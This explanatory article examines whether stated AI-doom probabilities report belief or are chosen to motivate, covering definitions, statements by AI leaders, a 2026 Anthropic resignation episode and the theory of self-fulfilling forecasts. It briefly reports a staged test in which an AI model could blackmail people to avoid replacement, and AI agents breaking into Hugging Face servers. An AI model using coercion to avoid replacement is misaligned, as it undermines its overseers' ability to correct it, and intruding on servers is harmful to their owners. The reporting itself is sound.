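# Risk Estimates Stated to Motivate Rather Than to Report Belief

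## What a stated risk figure can mean

A risk estimate is a number for how likely some harm is, such as a 70% chance of flooding this week or a 1 in 6 chance that humanity ruins its future this century. Listeners usually take the number as the speaker's honest reading of the evidence. But people who warn about a danger, or reassure others about it, sometimes defend their figure by saying that a high number will get people working or that a low one will keep them from despair. A motivational estimate is a figure that someone chooses or defends for its effect on effort or mood rather than its fit to the evidence. The practice can arise with any danger people can do something about. It matters a good deal in the debate about artificial intelligence, where researchers and company heads give percentages for the end of humanity and nobody can check them.

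### Credence and stated estimate

Probabilities for dice or car accidents rest on counts of past cases. No such count exists for human extinction, so its probability can only be a degree of belief, or credence, ranging from 0% (sure it will not happen) to 100% (sure it will). Bets can roughly measure credences. Someone with a 70% credence in rain tomorrow would think 70 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains. Credences can be faulty even when nobody can look up the right answer. For example, it is a mistake to give extinction by 2050 a higher probability than extinction by 2100, since anything that happens by 2050 has also happened by 2100.

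A stated estimate is the probability a person gives to others, who don't see the person's credence. The estimate may match that credence, or the speaker may have rounded it, shaded it to avoid ridicule, or picked it to make people act.

Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, asked the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord why he states risk figures with so little to go on. His book *The Precipice* gives numbers for many threats to humanity. Ord thought it almost irresponsible to call a risk "serious" and leave readers to guess whether he meant one in a million or something far higher. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, is more skeptical of such estimates. He recently put the danger from AI at 10–20% and told CNN that people who offer such probabilities are "just giving you their gut feeling", as Scribner (2026)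 reported in *Here's how AI could kill us all*. A gut feeling is still a credence, though perhaps a poor one, and a person can report it truthfully.

### What counts as doom

In AI, p(doom) is the informal name for someone's probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Much of the confusion about these figures arises because they refer to different events, even when people state them honestly. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists extinction, permanent disempowerment of humanity and the collapse of civilization as the usual meanings, and notes that no standard method exists for calculating the probability of any of them. In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) takes the term to mean extinction alone.

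The choice of which outcome counts as doom can more than double the number. *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* sets out estimates published in 2023 by Christiano, who formerly led OpenAI's language model alignment team. He gave 22% to AI systems taking over, 20% to most humans dying within ten years of the arrival of powerful AI, and 46% to humanity irreversibly spoiling its future in that time. These outcomes overlap. A takeover accounts for 11 of the 20 percentage points for mass death, and the other 9 come from causes such as more destructive wars. Christiano could truthfully have given 20%, 22% or 46% as his p(doom).

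Counting lesser disasters raises the figure further. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about "catastrophic" harm, which could mean a million deaths or 100 billion dollars in losses. The experts put the chance of such harm from dangerous AI capabilities alone at 21.5% by 2030. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, reports a project in which AI forecasting systems put the chance of AI killing roughly a billion people by 2030 below 0.5%. The forecasters also differed, so the definitions may not explain the whole gap, but quoting both figures as "the risk of AI catastrophe" would treat very different outcomes as the same.

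Writers also misreport deadlines. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, wrote that AI could kill all humans and that he put the chance at ">10% within the next decade". Shendruk quotes him correctly but a few lines later gives the deadline as 2030. If the risk were spread evenly over the ten years, a 10% chance for the decade would mean about a 4% chance for the first four years. The scholarly paper *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) misstates the outcome, citing Ord's 1 in 6 as a probability of human extinction when his figure also covers a collapse from which civilization never recovers.

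A risk figure also depends on whether the speaker assumes that very powerful AI will arrive. Ord puts the risk from AI this century at 10%, based on about a 50% chance that people build something more intelligent than humanity and, if they do, a 20% chance that humanity loses control of its future. Someone with the same beliefs who stated the risk on the assumption that such AI is built would say 20%.

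### What response the figure assumes

Even when the event and the deadline are fixed, a risk figure depends on what people will do about the danger. No-response risk is the probability of the harm if nobody does more to prevent it than they do now. Overall risk is the probability after accounting for the efforts people are expected to make.

Take a danger that carries a 30% risk with no further response and a 6% risk with a full one, and suppose for simplicity that these are the only two possibilities. A full response is 75% likely. The overall risk is then the average of the two, weighted by how likely each is:

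0.75 × 6% + 0.25 × 30% = 4.5% + 7.5% = 12%

A person with these beliefs can honestly say "30%", "12%" or "6%", provided the listener knows which question the person is answering. A listener who mistakes the 30% for the overall risk will think the danger is two and a half times as large as the speaker does, and one who mistakes the 6% for it will think the danger is half as large.

Ord's estimate depends on how humanity responds. His 1 in 6 allows for efforts to reduce the dangers. If humanity carries on mostly ignoring them, his figure is about 1 in 3, and he thinks humanity could remove nearly all of the risk if it "really got [its] act together". He compares the situation to Russian roulette with two bullets in the gun, one of which people will probably take out. He published the 1 in 6 because a best guess at the chance of something happening is, he told Wiblin and colleagues, "just what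 a probability normally means". He also finds "business as usual" hard to define. It could mean that effort stays at today's level or that it keeps growing at today's rate. These give different answers, so a no-response figure is also vague.

Surveys can state the assumption in the question, with mixed success. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) took a question about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment from a 2023 survey of AI researchers and added an instruction to assume that AI companies "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention". Answers to this version come close to estimates of no-response risk, though they still allow for the companies' own safety work. The median answer was 5% among the researchers in 2023 and between 40 and 60% in the new survey before the event began. Little of that gap can safely be attributed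 to the added instruction, because the new respondents had chosen to attend a Harvard talk on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Kestin and Soares warn against reading the comparison too closely.

The study by Saeri and colleagues allows a better comparison because the same panel rated each risk twice. The panel estimated a 21.5% chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities with no additional measures against AI risks, and 12% with "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts". The description of those efforts was deliberately short, so one expert may have pictured a treaty and another a few industry standards. Calculating an overall risk from the two figures also requires an estimate of how likely the efforts are to happen.

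In ordinary conversation, hardly anyone says what response to the risk their estimate assumes. *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating*, a blog essay, suggests that part of the wide disagreement over AI risk arises because some people assume strict regulation and others assume none. This is plausible, though the essay doesn't measure how much of the disagreement it explains. A speaker can also mix the risk without a response and the risk after one in a single answer, as Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, did in 2025 when he called the underlying risk high but expressed faith that humanity would rise to meet it.

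### Five things a figure can be

When somebody states a probability of disaster, then, the figure may be any of these:

1. A report of credence: how likely the harm seems to the speaker, often with no settled view of what response the figure assumes.
2. A statement of no-response risk (the 30% in the example).
3. A statement of overall risk (the 12%).
4. A figure chosen for effect, which is to say a motivational estimate.
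5. A sincere belief that motive has already bent.

A speaker who has thought the matter through will give the same number for their credence and for the overall risk. Many speakers have not thought it through, and Hinton's remark about gut feelings suggests that he would not claim to have. The 6% in the example is conditional, like the 30%, and is just as honest if the speaker states the condition. Any of these figures can mislead a listener, who can easily clear up the confusion by asking what event the figure covers, by when, and under what assumptions. The problem is deeper only when the speaker chose the figure for effect or holds a belief distorted by motive, because even a full description of the event would leave the listener with a number that the evidence did not produce.

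Harford retells an old story from Carissa Véliz's book *Prophecy*, in which Louis XI of France meant to execute his astrologer and first asked the man to predict his own death. The astrologer replied that he would die three days before the king. Whatever he believed, he chose the prediction for what it would make Louis do. Modern cases are less clear-cut, partly because an estimate stated to motivate people can still be true. A speaker with the beliefs in the example could say "30%" purely to rouse an audience, and the number would be a correct no-response risk. Any deception would lie in letting the audience take it for the overall risk. Climate scientists may be tempted to do this. The essay on self-defeating predictions argues that they stress the harms of inaction in the popular press because a forecast that allowed for society's response might calm the worry that drives the response.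 The essay gives this as a likely explanation and cites no scientist who admits to it.

A stated risk figure can be sincere and still be distorted by motivated reasoning, which means weighing evidence so as to reach a conclusion one wants, usually without noticing. The distortion can go in either direction. A researcher who loves building AI has a reason to find the danger small, and one who has given up a career to fight the danger has a reason to find it large. Both may state exactly the probability they believe, and the fault is then in how they formed that belief.

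The mathematician Timothy Gowers describes something close to this in himself in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026). He writes that part of him had been "actively resisting" thinking about the subject, because he might end up with moral responsibilities he would rather avoid. He asks whether, if he came to believe in a 30% chance of extinction within five years, he could look his small grandson in the face without making a big effort to reduce the risk. He had once left Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* unread for a similar reason, having heard that nobody could read it and go on eating meat. Gowers was avoiding evidence rather than misweighing it, and he noticed himself doing so. Cases are harder to find among people who never notice, because they can't report what they are doing.

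### What would change the figure

One way to tell the five apart is to ask whether new evidence about the danger or new evidence about the audience would change the figure. If engineers discover that the hazard in the example is easier to contain than anyone thought, all the honest figures should fall. If a psychologist shows that people give up when they hear a risk above 20%, the hazard itself hasn't changed, so an honest speaker has no reason to revise the 30% or the 6%, but a speaker who chose 30% to motivate people has good reason to lower it to 19%.

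The test needs care when applied to overall risk, which depends partly on what people will do. Looking back on *The Precipice* some years later, Ord separates risks that people have actually lowered from risks that they have discovered were always lower. Climate change is an example of both, since action has cut emissions below what they would otherwise have been, and research suggests that temperatures respond less to emissions than many had feared. So if governments sign a treaty that makes a full response 95% likely, the overall risk in the example should drop from 12% to about 7%, though the hazard has not changed. An honest estimate can therefore change with news about the audience, including news about how people will react to the estimate itself. This is why some theorists look for self-consistent estimates, which are probabilities that remain correct after people have heard them.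 Such news should not change the two conditional figures, so a listener who suspects that an estimate is motivational does well to ask for them.

The direction in which a stated risk figure changes can also help show whether it reports belief or is meant to motivate. If the public grows complacent, a full response becomes less likely, so an honest estimate of the overall risk rises. A speaker who wants to rouse people will also raise their figure, so the two look alike. If the public despairs and stops trying, an honest estimate rises again, but a speaker who wants to lift people's spirits lowers theirs.

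Outsiders can seldom apply any of this with certainty. They cannot see the speaker's credence, and the speaker can also choose an answer to "what would change your mind?" for effect. Someone whose reasoning is motivated will sincerely say that only evidence about the danger counts. To detect the bias, an outsider would have to watch that person for years and see whether good and bad news of equal weight moved the figure equally, and few people restate their estimates often enough for that. Evidence about the danger and evidence about the audience also tend to arrive together. Hubinger's post came less than two months after AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. That break-in was evidence about what AI systems might do, and Harford thinks it may also be why the post drew such a strong reaction. Someone who raises their figure after such an event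 could be responding to either kind of evidence.

The usual way to check forecasters, as Harford notes, is to set a deadline and wait. This doesn't work well for a forecast that everyone will die, because no one would be left to confirm it. Without that check, the best evidence of why someone gave a figure is usually their own explanation, and a few prominent people have been surprisingly frank about theirs.

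## What AI leaders and researchers have said about their figures

In June 2025 the podcaster Lex Fridman told Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that his own p(doom) was about 10% and asked for Pichai's. Pichai gave no number. He said that a large company can achieve almost anything if its people all work toward one goal, but that humanity is much harder to organize. If the probability of doom is high, though, he said in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sundar Pichai*, sooner or later "all of humanity is aligned" on preventing the disaster. He called this a "self-modulating aspect" of the problem, and it left him optimistic even though he thought "the underlying risk is actually pretty high".

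He was claiming that a great danger will cause people to notice it, act together and reduce it. His "underlying risk" is roughly the risk if nobody responds, and his optimism is about the overall risk, so he was sincerely describing two different quantities, though he put no number on either. He did not admit to overstating or understating the risk for effect, although a hurried listener could hear it that way. Such an admission would have to mention his own choice of words, as in "I tell people the risk is high so that they will unite".

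The transcript has two versions of this remark. In the clip of the answer that opens the episode, the words "that doesn't mean" come before the part about the underlying risk, which nearly reverses the meaning. The podcast's transcripts carry a warning that they may contain errors, and the longer version fits the rest of the answer better.

Elon Musk has come closer to defending a belief by its benefits. In an interview with BlackRock head Larry Fink at the World Economic Forum in Davos on January 22, 2026, Musk acknowledged the risks of AI, mentioning a *Terminator* scenario that nobody wants, and ended by encouraging everyone to be excited about the future. He said that for quality of life, it is "better to err on the side of being an optimist and wrong" than to be a pessimist who turns out to be right, as Akram (2026) reported in *Elon Musk at Davos 2026*.

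Musk openly preferred a pleasant error to an unpleasant truth, but he was talking about a person's general outlook and gave no probability. Elsewhere he has put the risk from AI as high as 20%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, and nothing he said at Davos implies that he skewed that number. Someone who applied his advice to a risk figure would be giving a motivational estimate. If they talked themselves into believing it, they would sincerely hold a belief that they had deliberately let their motives distort.

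### Jensen Huang's zero percent

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, has spent much of 2026 complaining about the effects of other people's predictions. In January he said on the podcast *No Priors* (Çelebi, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams "doomsday" AI narratives*) that when 90% of the messaging is about the end of the world, "we're scaring people from making the investments in AI that makes it safer" (quoted in TechSpot). In the spring he worried that talk of an AI apocalypse would put students off software engineering just when the United States needed more engineers (Ma, 2026, *Jensen Huang says some CEOs have a 'God complex'*). By late September he was saying "Enough predictions" and calling them "hurtful" (Scribner, 2026, *Enough predictions*).

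Someone who believed in a 15% risk might take these complaints as a reason to keep quiet about it, but they are not a reason to think the risk is low, and Huang has not offered them as one. He appeals to evidence when he disputes the warnings themselves. In the spring he asked fellow chief executives to stick to "the facts", and in September he said that predictions of humanity's destruction within a few years were not based on science, according to CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"* (2026).

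That month Huang also gave his own figure, saying "There is a 0% chance" of an AI doomsday, as quoted by Hong (2026) in *'They must be doing it for ulterior reasons'*. Taken literally, this would mean that nothing an AI system did could change his mind. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, multiplies the prior odds by a number that measures the strength of the new evidence, and zero times anything is zero. Huang probably meant that the chance is too small to bother with. The figure appears to report what he believes, and he has never said that he chose it to protect investment.

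Nvidia sells the chips that AI runs on, so a low figure suits its business, but that is only a reason to check Huang's arguments. Huang himself has attributed motives to other people. In the spring he acknowledged that those who warn of an apocalypse are trying to be helpful. On September 10, according to Bomey (2026) in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, he dismissed the latest fears as a way for the cybersecurity sector to drum up business. Less than two weeks later he said that AI leaders who spread such stories must have "ulterior reasons". He may have been thinking of different people each time. Still, people can easily come up with a motive for almost any figure, which is a good reason not to rely on motives the speaker never stated.

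### Hinton, Bengio and Amodei

Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, recalled that he has put the odds of catastrophe at 10–20%. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, quotes a much wider range from 2023, "between 10% and 50%". Hinton regards all such numbers as gut feelings, so the difference between the two ranges may not mean much. He is reporting what he believes, and his explanation of where such figures come from does not involve their effect on an audience.

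Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton for work on neural networks, also turned to activism in 2023. According to Alexander, he expressed regret over his life's work and warned that AI could have a "catastrophic impact". Bengio attached no probability to this warning, so there is no figure to classify.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has given several risk estimates. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports his p(doom), the probability that AI destroys humanity, as 10–25%. In 2025 he told Axios that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which could include much less severe outcomes. Both figures appear to report what he believes, though, as is common with such estimates, it is unclear what counts as doom.

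In August 2026, Amodei answered the complaint that AI leaders had turned the public against AI by dwelling on its risks. In remarks quoted on the blog of the programmer Willison (2026), he blamed a "crisis of trust" that goes back decades and rejected advice that Anthropic should run a glossy, positive campaign. He said that people already find it deceptive to hear that AI will cure cancer, and that what would work is "actually curing cancer". His stated objection to spin is that it would fail, which is weaker evidence of candor than a statement that he would refuse to spin even if it worked. But he was discussing the tone of a campaign, and he did not defend his 10–25% estimate by its effect on people.

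The frankest statement about choosing something for its effect came from a less famous person. Anthropic researchers had staged a scenario in which an AI model could use blackmail to avoid being replaced, and news of the result spread widely. A member of the company's alignment-science team told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the point was to have "results that are visceral enough to land with people", above all policymakers who had never thought about the problem. In the remark, which Willison (2026) posted in March, the team member identified an audience and an intended effect, as a real admission would. However, the remark was about a demonstration. Other people can rerun a demonstration, unlike a probability chosen for effect, and argue about whether the setup was realistic.

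Explicit cases are few. None of these leaders, including Pichai and Huang, has said that he states a high probability of catastrophe to spur work, or a low one to prevent despair or protect investment. Musk praised optimism without giving a number, and Huang did not defend his number by citing its effects. The practice may be more common than the admissions suggest, since anyone who picks a figure for its effect has an obvious reason not to say so.

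### The Coxon episode

The charge that risk figures are picked for effect became front-page news in September 2026. On September 8, Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic after four months and wrote on X that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", adding, "This is not a marketing stunt." Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, replied that Coxon was right and wrote, "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He gave a personal estimate of more than 10% within the next decade and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Axios reported both posts in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026).

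Hubinger worded his figure as a report of his own belief, but it is imprecise, because "more than 10%" could mean 11% or 60%. He also said that the risk from current models remained low. His concern was AI systems that help build ever more capable successors, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push*. He did not say how much regulation or outside safety work the figure assumes, so it is hard to tell whether he meant the overall risk or something closer to the risk if there were no response.

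In a claim that drew less notice, Coxon wrote that if anything, many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible", while expressing fear in private. If this is true, the industry's motivational estimates are too low, and people choose them to protect their reputations. Samuel Marks, another senior safety researcher at Anthropic, gave this some support when he wrote that more senior employees are generally more concerned. Coxon was in a position to know, but he was describing other people's conduct and named nobody, so his claim is not an admission by anyone who chose their words this way.

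Coxon's post passed 100 million views within days. Jan Leike's similar resignation from OpenAI in 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and a warning from a departing Anthropic researcher in February 2026 drew about 1 million. Lichtenberg attributes the difference mainly to timing, because the public had turned against data centers by the time Coxon posted. He also cites Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein on "availability cascades", in which a claim comes to seem more plausible just because people keep hearing it. Such a cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the larger audience is no evidence that Coxon was more right than Leike.

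The reaction offered a small test of Pichai's idea that alarm unites people. Within about two days, Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, had called the risk "scary as hell", Senator Bernie Sanders was working on a bill to pause AI development, and a former British Treasury minister had called for an international treaty. This is the sort of response Pichai predicted, or at least the talk that comes before one. Marks, however, said in his post that developers believe their technology could cause extinction and that commercial pressure is one reason the companies push ahead regardless. People who already share the alarm are still competing with each other, so alarm alone may not be enough to unite people.

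### The charge of fear marketing

Anthropic was weeks from selling shares to the public, at a price that could value it at $2 trillion, so many people saw Hubinger's post as either a dreadful blunder or a calculated dose of fear marketing, as Axios put it. On the second reading, warning that a technology could kill everyone promotes it by implying that it can also do business tasks such as accounting. Alexander lists two other versions of the charge: that talk of extinction distracts from harms AI is doing now, and that it invites regulation only a few large companies could survive.

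Some critics don't accuse anyone of lying. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour calls the warnings "criti-hype", the scholar Lee Vinsel's term for criticism that feeds the hype it criticizes. He doesn't doubt that Coxon and Hubinger believe what they say, but he thinks they are mistaken because, in his view, a language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat does. Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, likewise argues that extinction warnings can double as advertising. Investors may like the warnings. Peck (2026), in *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries*, described the prospect of apocalypse as "surprisingly bullish".

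All of that could be true even if Hubinger's 10% was an honest estimate, because a warning can raise a share price without anyone having chosen it for that purpose. The estimate would be motivational only if he stated a figure he did not hold or picked it for its effect on the sale, and evidence that investors were pleased does little to show that he did either.

His insistence that he sincerely believes it doesn't settle the question either, because a marketer would say the same. Settling it would require evidence that is much more likely under one of the two accounts than under the other.

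Money that people give up is better evidence. Coxon resigned two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, and told Axios, in *Scoop* (2026), that he had nothing left to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still holds equity in OpenAI, his previous employer, so excitement about AI in general could still make him richer. But if he had wanted to profit from Anthropic's share sale, he would surely have waited the two months. Alexander gives the similar case of Daniel Kokotajlo, who puts the chance of AI killing everyone at about 80%. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a promise not to criticize the company, though refusing could have cost him $2 million in equity.

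Statements made before there was anything to sell are also hard to explain as marketing. Alexander points to a 62-page record of a debate from October 2013 in which Amodei discussed the danger of superintelligence with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed then, and Amodei had no job in technology. Alexander adds that academics with no company behind them are as worried as people inside the companies, and concludes that the marketing stories are "clearly false". His evidence rules out the idea that the companies invented the fear, but it is less useful against the milder suspicion that they choose when and how loudly to voice a fear they really have. It also doesn't show whether 10–25% is the right number now.

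A company that used doom to sell shares would presumably do so in its prospectus. Anthropic's prospectus warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and concedes that the concern exists inside the company. Nolan thought these were perhaps the wildest risk disclosures ever from a company going public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, found instead that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger "quite a lot" to sound like a normal company. Both can be right, since Nolan was comparing Anthropic with other companies and Mowshowitz was comparing the filing with what Anthropic's own staff say. Mowshowitz's reading counts against the fear-marketing theory and fits Coxon's remark about sounding sensible. However, lawyers write prospectuses largely to ward off lawsuits, so their tone is a poor guide to what anyone believes. The Information's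 *Why An Anthropic Researcher's Terminator-Style Warning Caught Fire* treated the warning as a possible complication for the share sale, so it would be odd for the company to have planned it as marketing.

Critics also point to what AI companies do. *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (Center for AI Safety, 2026) quotes a statement that the Center and others signed on November 18, just before the sale, saying that Anthropic warns of self-improving AI escaping human control "yet races to build it first". The company's failure to stop is perhaps decent evidence of poor judgment, but it is weak evidence that its leaders don't believe their own figures. Seymour reports that people in the industry justify continuing by saying that if careful developers hold back, careless ones will get there first. A person could sincerely believe this and keep building while putting the risk at 10% or even 25%.

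Most of this evidence concerns Coxon, Amodei or the company. For Hubinger, private records would be the most telling. The charge would hold if he had given colleagues a figure of around 1% in the months before the post, and fail if internal messages showed him saying 15% or 20% to people he had no reason to impress. Seymour calls the post officially sanctioned, so it would help to know whether anyone in Anthropic's press office asked for it or was alarmed by it. It would also be suspicious if Hubinger's figure fell after the shares were sold, without any good news about safety.

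Hubinger could still sincerely hold a belief that his motives have distorted, since he has built a career on the danger from misaligned AI. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, had long expected AI to advance fairly gradually and turn out safe. In September he said he now saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). His change of mind is some sign that he is responding to evidence, but he announced it while joining OpenAI's nonprofit safety team, so his new view also suits his new work.

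### Declining to give a number

Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for over two decades and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, dislikes stating a p(doom) at all. His reasons go back at least to a 2008 essay in which he advised that people usually shouldn't express a judgment as a numerical probability if they reached it without numbers. He has also said that forcing intuitions into numbers may harm one's own thinking, and that he avoids doing it. He would rather ask people what minimum policy they think would prevent extinction.

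That question also leaves unclear whose policy is meant, and a treaty among all the major powers is very different from a rule in one country. And because any policy can only lower the chance of extinction, somebody still has to use probabilities to decide whether 10% is low enough or whether it must be 1%.

Others who dislike p(doom) worry about how people use the numbers. Two people who both say "30%" tend to assume that they agree, even when they have different outcomes and deadlines in mind. Some people dismiss anyone whose number is too far from their own. A bare probability can also make the future sound like the weather, as if nobody could change it. One reply to this last objection is that a single person's best efforts might change the overall risk by less than a hundredth of a percentage point, so most people can sensibly forecast it much as they would forecast rain. This reasoning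 does not apply to the head of a large AI company, or to everyone acting together.

The main defense of asking people for a figure is the one Ord gave for publishing his own, that words leave more unclear than rough numbers do. AI researchers are often so cheerful in conversation that a stranger would never guess they expect the worst. The debate show *Doom Debates* asks its guests for their p(doom), and its host argues that the answers often explain the guests' politics. When the physicist Max Tegmark and the policy analyst Dean Ball argued there about whether to ban superintelligence, Tegmark put his figure above 90% and Ball put his below 0.1%. If a ban halved the risk, it would remove 45 percentage points for someone at 90% and 0.05 points for someone at 0.1%, which is 900 times less. Two people that far apart could agree about everything else and still disagree about a ban. The influence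 could also run the other way, if a dislike of bans made a low figure attractive.

The host concedes that finer differences, such as between 30% and 70%, hardly matter for this purpose. An estimate in the middle of the range may not explain even a major decision. Hinton, who says 10–20%, left Google to warn the public, while Amodei, who says 10–25%, runs a company building the technology. Coxon resigned over a danger that Hubinger also believes in, but Hubinger stayed. Understanding these choices would require asking each of them what he thinks would happen if people like him stopped.

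## How a published prediction changes its own outcome

Sundar Pichai's optimism about AI is based on the idea that people who hear of a great danger will act to reduce it. The sociologist Robert Merton pointed out in 1936 that public forecasts about society often fail because people hear them. One of his examples was Karl Marx's prediction that capitalism would make workers steadily poorer, which helped inspire workers to organize. Their unions slowed the decline Marx expected. Merton later called such a forecast a "suicidal prophecy". It is now usually called a self-defeating prediction, one that becomes less likely to come true because people believe it.

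Merton is better known for describing the opposite case, a prediction that comes true because people believe it. Merton (1948), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, imagined a healthy bank in 1932 whose depositors hear a rumor that it can't pay them. They rush to withdraw their money, and the bank fails because no bank keeps enough cash to pay everyone at once. The rumor was false when it began, but the withdrawals made it true two days later. Whoever started it can point to the failure as proof of having been right all along.

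A prediction of failure can cause the failure or prevent it. Merton mentions a student who is so sure of failing an exam that he spends his time worrying instead of studying, and fails. Levmore (2026), in *Capital Markets and Oracles*, describes a teacher whose warning of likely failure frightens a student into studying harder and passing.

To show that a prediction changed its own outcome, a researcher has to work out what would have happened if people had believed something else. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, includes this comparison in his definition of a self-fulfilling prophecy. Sometimes researchers can make the comparison by experiment. For example, psychologists have told teachers that certain pupils, actually chosen at random, had special potential, and then compared those pupils with their classmates at the end of the year. Biggs says self-defeating predictions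 have received little attention from researchers, and he omits them from his survey for lack of space.

Philosophers used to count a prediction as self-fulfilling only if announcing it turned it from false to true. *The Significance of Self-Fulfilling Science* (Lowe, 2018) describes a looser definition, proposed by Matthew Kopec in 2011, which requires only that the announcement change the event's probability. Risk figures need the looser definition, because a warning seldom makes a disaster certain or impossible. Lowe discusses a possible real example from experiments published in 1981. People put 40–60% of their resources into a common fund, although a strict version of economic theory predicted they would put in nothing. Economics graduate students put in only about 20%. Learning the theory may have made them behave more as it predicts, but selfish people may also be more likely to study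 economics.

### A forecast that allows for the reaction

A public forecast about people can be right without luck even if announcing it changes the outcome, as two papers showed in 1954. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, considered a forecast of a market price that suppliers hear and act on. The economist Herbert Simon considered election polls that might sway voters. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, sets out the argument the two papers share.

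Call the published figure P, and call the probability that results from publishing it p. A reaction function, R, turns one into the other:

p = R(P)

A published figure P is self-consistent if R(P) = P, meaning that the figure is still correct after people react to it. Mathematicians call such a value a fixed point. At least one exists if R is bounded (the outcome stays between some floor and some ceiling) and continuous (a tiny change in the published figure never makes the outcome jump).

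For a single probability, the proof uses the gap between the resulting risk and the published one, R(P) − P. Because a risk must lie between 0% and 100%, the gap can't be negative if the forecaster publishes 0%, or positive if the forecaster publishes 100%. The gap changes smoothly as the published figure rises from 0% to 100%, so it must equal zero at some figure, where the published and resulting risks are the same. Forecasts of several quantities at once require a more general result, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which both 1954 papers used.

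The proof fails if R jumps. Suppose a legislature will pass an emergency law if and only if the published risk is at least 20%, and the law would cut the risk from 40% to 5%. Then publishing 20% or more leads to a risk of 5%, and publishing less leads to a risk of 40%, so no published figure can be correct. Jumps matter less when a danger depends on many people with different thresholds for acting, because their combined response is close to a smooth curve.

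Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, argued that at least one correct forecast exists in most cases where public predictions defeat themselves. But *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) presents a model of trade under uncertainty in which a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster draws on a very narrow class of data.

Even when a correct forecast exists, it can be hard to find. The forecaster has to know R, which depends on how far the audience believes the forecast. The correct figure changes with the degree of belief, so Palacio-Vera warns that public forecasters may never discover it. There can also be more than one correct forecast. For example, either "the bank is safe" or "the bank will fail" may come true if every depositor believes it.

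Researchers have not determined R even for elections, which happen often and leave detailed records. A poll can draw voters toward the leading party (the bandwagon effect) or the trailing one (the underdog effect). Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues note in *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions* that published studies differ on how strong each effect is. The survey experiment in *How are Voters Influenced by Opinion Polls?* found a bandwagon effect but no sign of an underdog effect. Warnings of human extinction have no comparable record from which to estimate R.

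### When alarm helps and when it hurts

Two invented cases show how much depends on the audience. In the first, alarm spurs effort:

risk = 0.40 − 0.6P

If people hear that the risk is 0%, they do nothing about it and the risk is 40%. Each ten points added to the published figure cuts the risk by six points, until the risk reaches zero at a published figure of about 67%. In the second case, alarm breeds despair:

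risk = 0.10 + 0.6P

People who hear a published estimate of 0% keep working cheerfully and hold the actual risk to 10%, but every ten percentage points added to the estimate raise the risk by six points.

Setting the risk equal to P gives the self-consistent estimate. In the first case, P = 0.40 − 0.6P, so 1.6P = 0.40 and P is 25%. In the second, P = 0.10 + 0.6P, so 0.4P = 0.10 and P is again 25%. Any other published figure will turn out wrong, and the two cases go wrong in opposite directions:

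| Stated estimate | Resulting risk if alarm spurs effort | Resulting risk if alarm breeds despair |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 34% | 16% |
| 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 50% | 10% | 40% |

A speaker who cares only about reducing the danger should exaggerate it if alarm spurs effort and play it down if alarm breeds despair. Someone who says 50% to rouse people raises the risk from 25% to 40% if alarm breeds despair. A speaker who thinks the two cases equally likely gains nothing on average by stating any figure up to 67%, because the two resulting risks always average 25%. If the speaker is 70% confident that alarm spurs effort, saying 50% lowers the expected risk to 19%, an improvement of six points, compared with 15 points if the speaker could be sure.

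The effect of a prediction can also reverse with time. Levmore imagines the investor Warren Buffett announcing that private equity, which buys stakes in companies whose shares don't trade publicly, is overvalued. Investors who trust him pull their money out, so the value of private equity firms falls and he looks right. But with less money to invest, those firms then buy only their best prospects, and their rate of return rises. Levmore concedes that this would be hard to test with real data. An alarming risk figure might motivate people for a year and then wear them out. A speaker who studied only the first reaction would then misjudge the figure's effect.

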